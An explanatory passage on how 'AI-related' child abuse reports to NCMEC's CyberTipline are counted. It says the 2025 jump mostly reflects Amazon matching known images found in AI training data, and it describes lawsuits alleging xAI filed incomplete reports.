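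### What an "AI-related" report counts

US companies must report apparent child abuse material on their services to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. The company filing a report can mark it as involving generative AI, but that mark does not establish that AI made the image. The number of reports involving AI is still often used to show how fast generated images are spreading.

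Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the centre had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train AI models. Amazon was matching files against records of images already known to investigators. Most of the rise therefore reflects Amazon finding old images in its training data, not an increase in newly generated ones.

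New images are not necessarily rare. If even a tenth of the million reports came from other sources, those 100,000 would exceed the total for 2024. The published total doesn't show how many of them involved a generated picture and how many involved an old one that someone uploaded to a chatbot.

When a company finds a known image in training data, it should delete the file and say where it came from, so that investigators can act against the source. A new image may show a child nobody has identified yet, and the report needs to help police find the user who made it. According to Le Fil IA, the state lawsuits allege that xAI filed tens of thousands of incomplete reports, leaving the centre unable to act in 90% of cases. A company could formally meet a duty to report by filing such reports, and each would still count towards the annual total.
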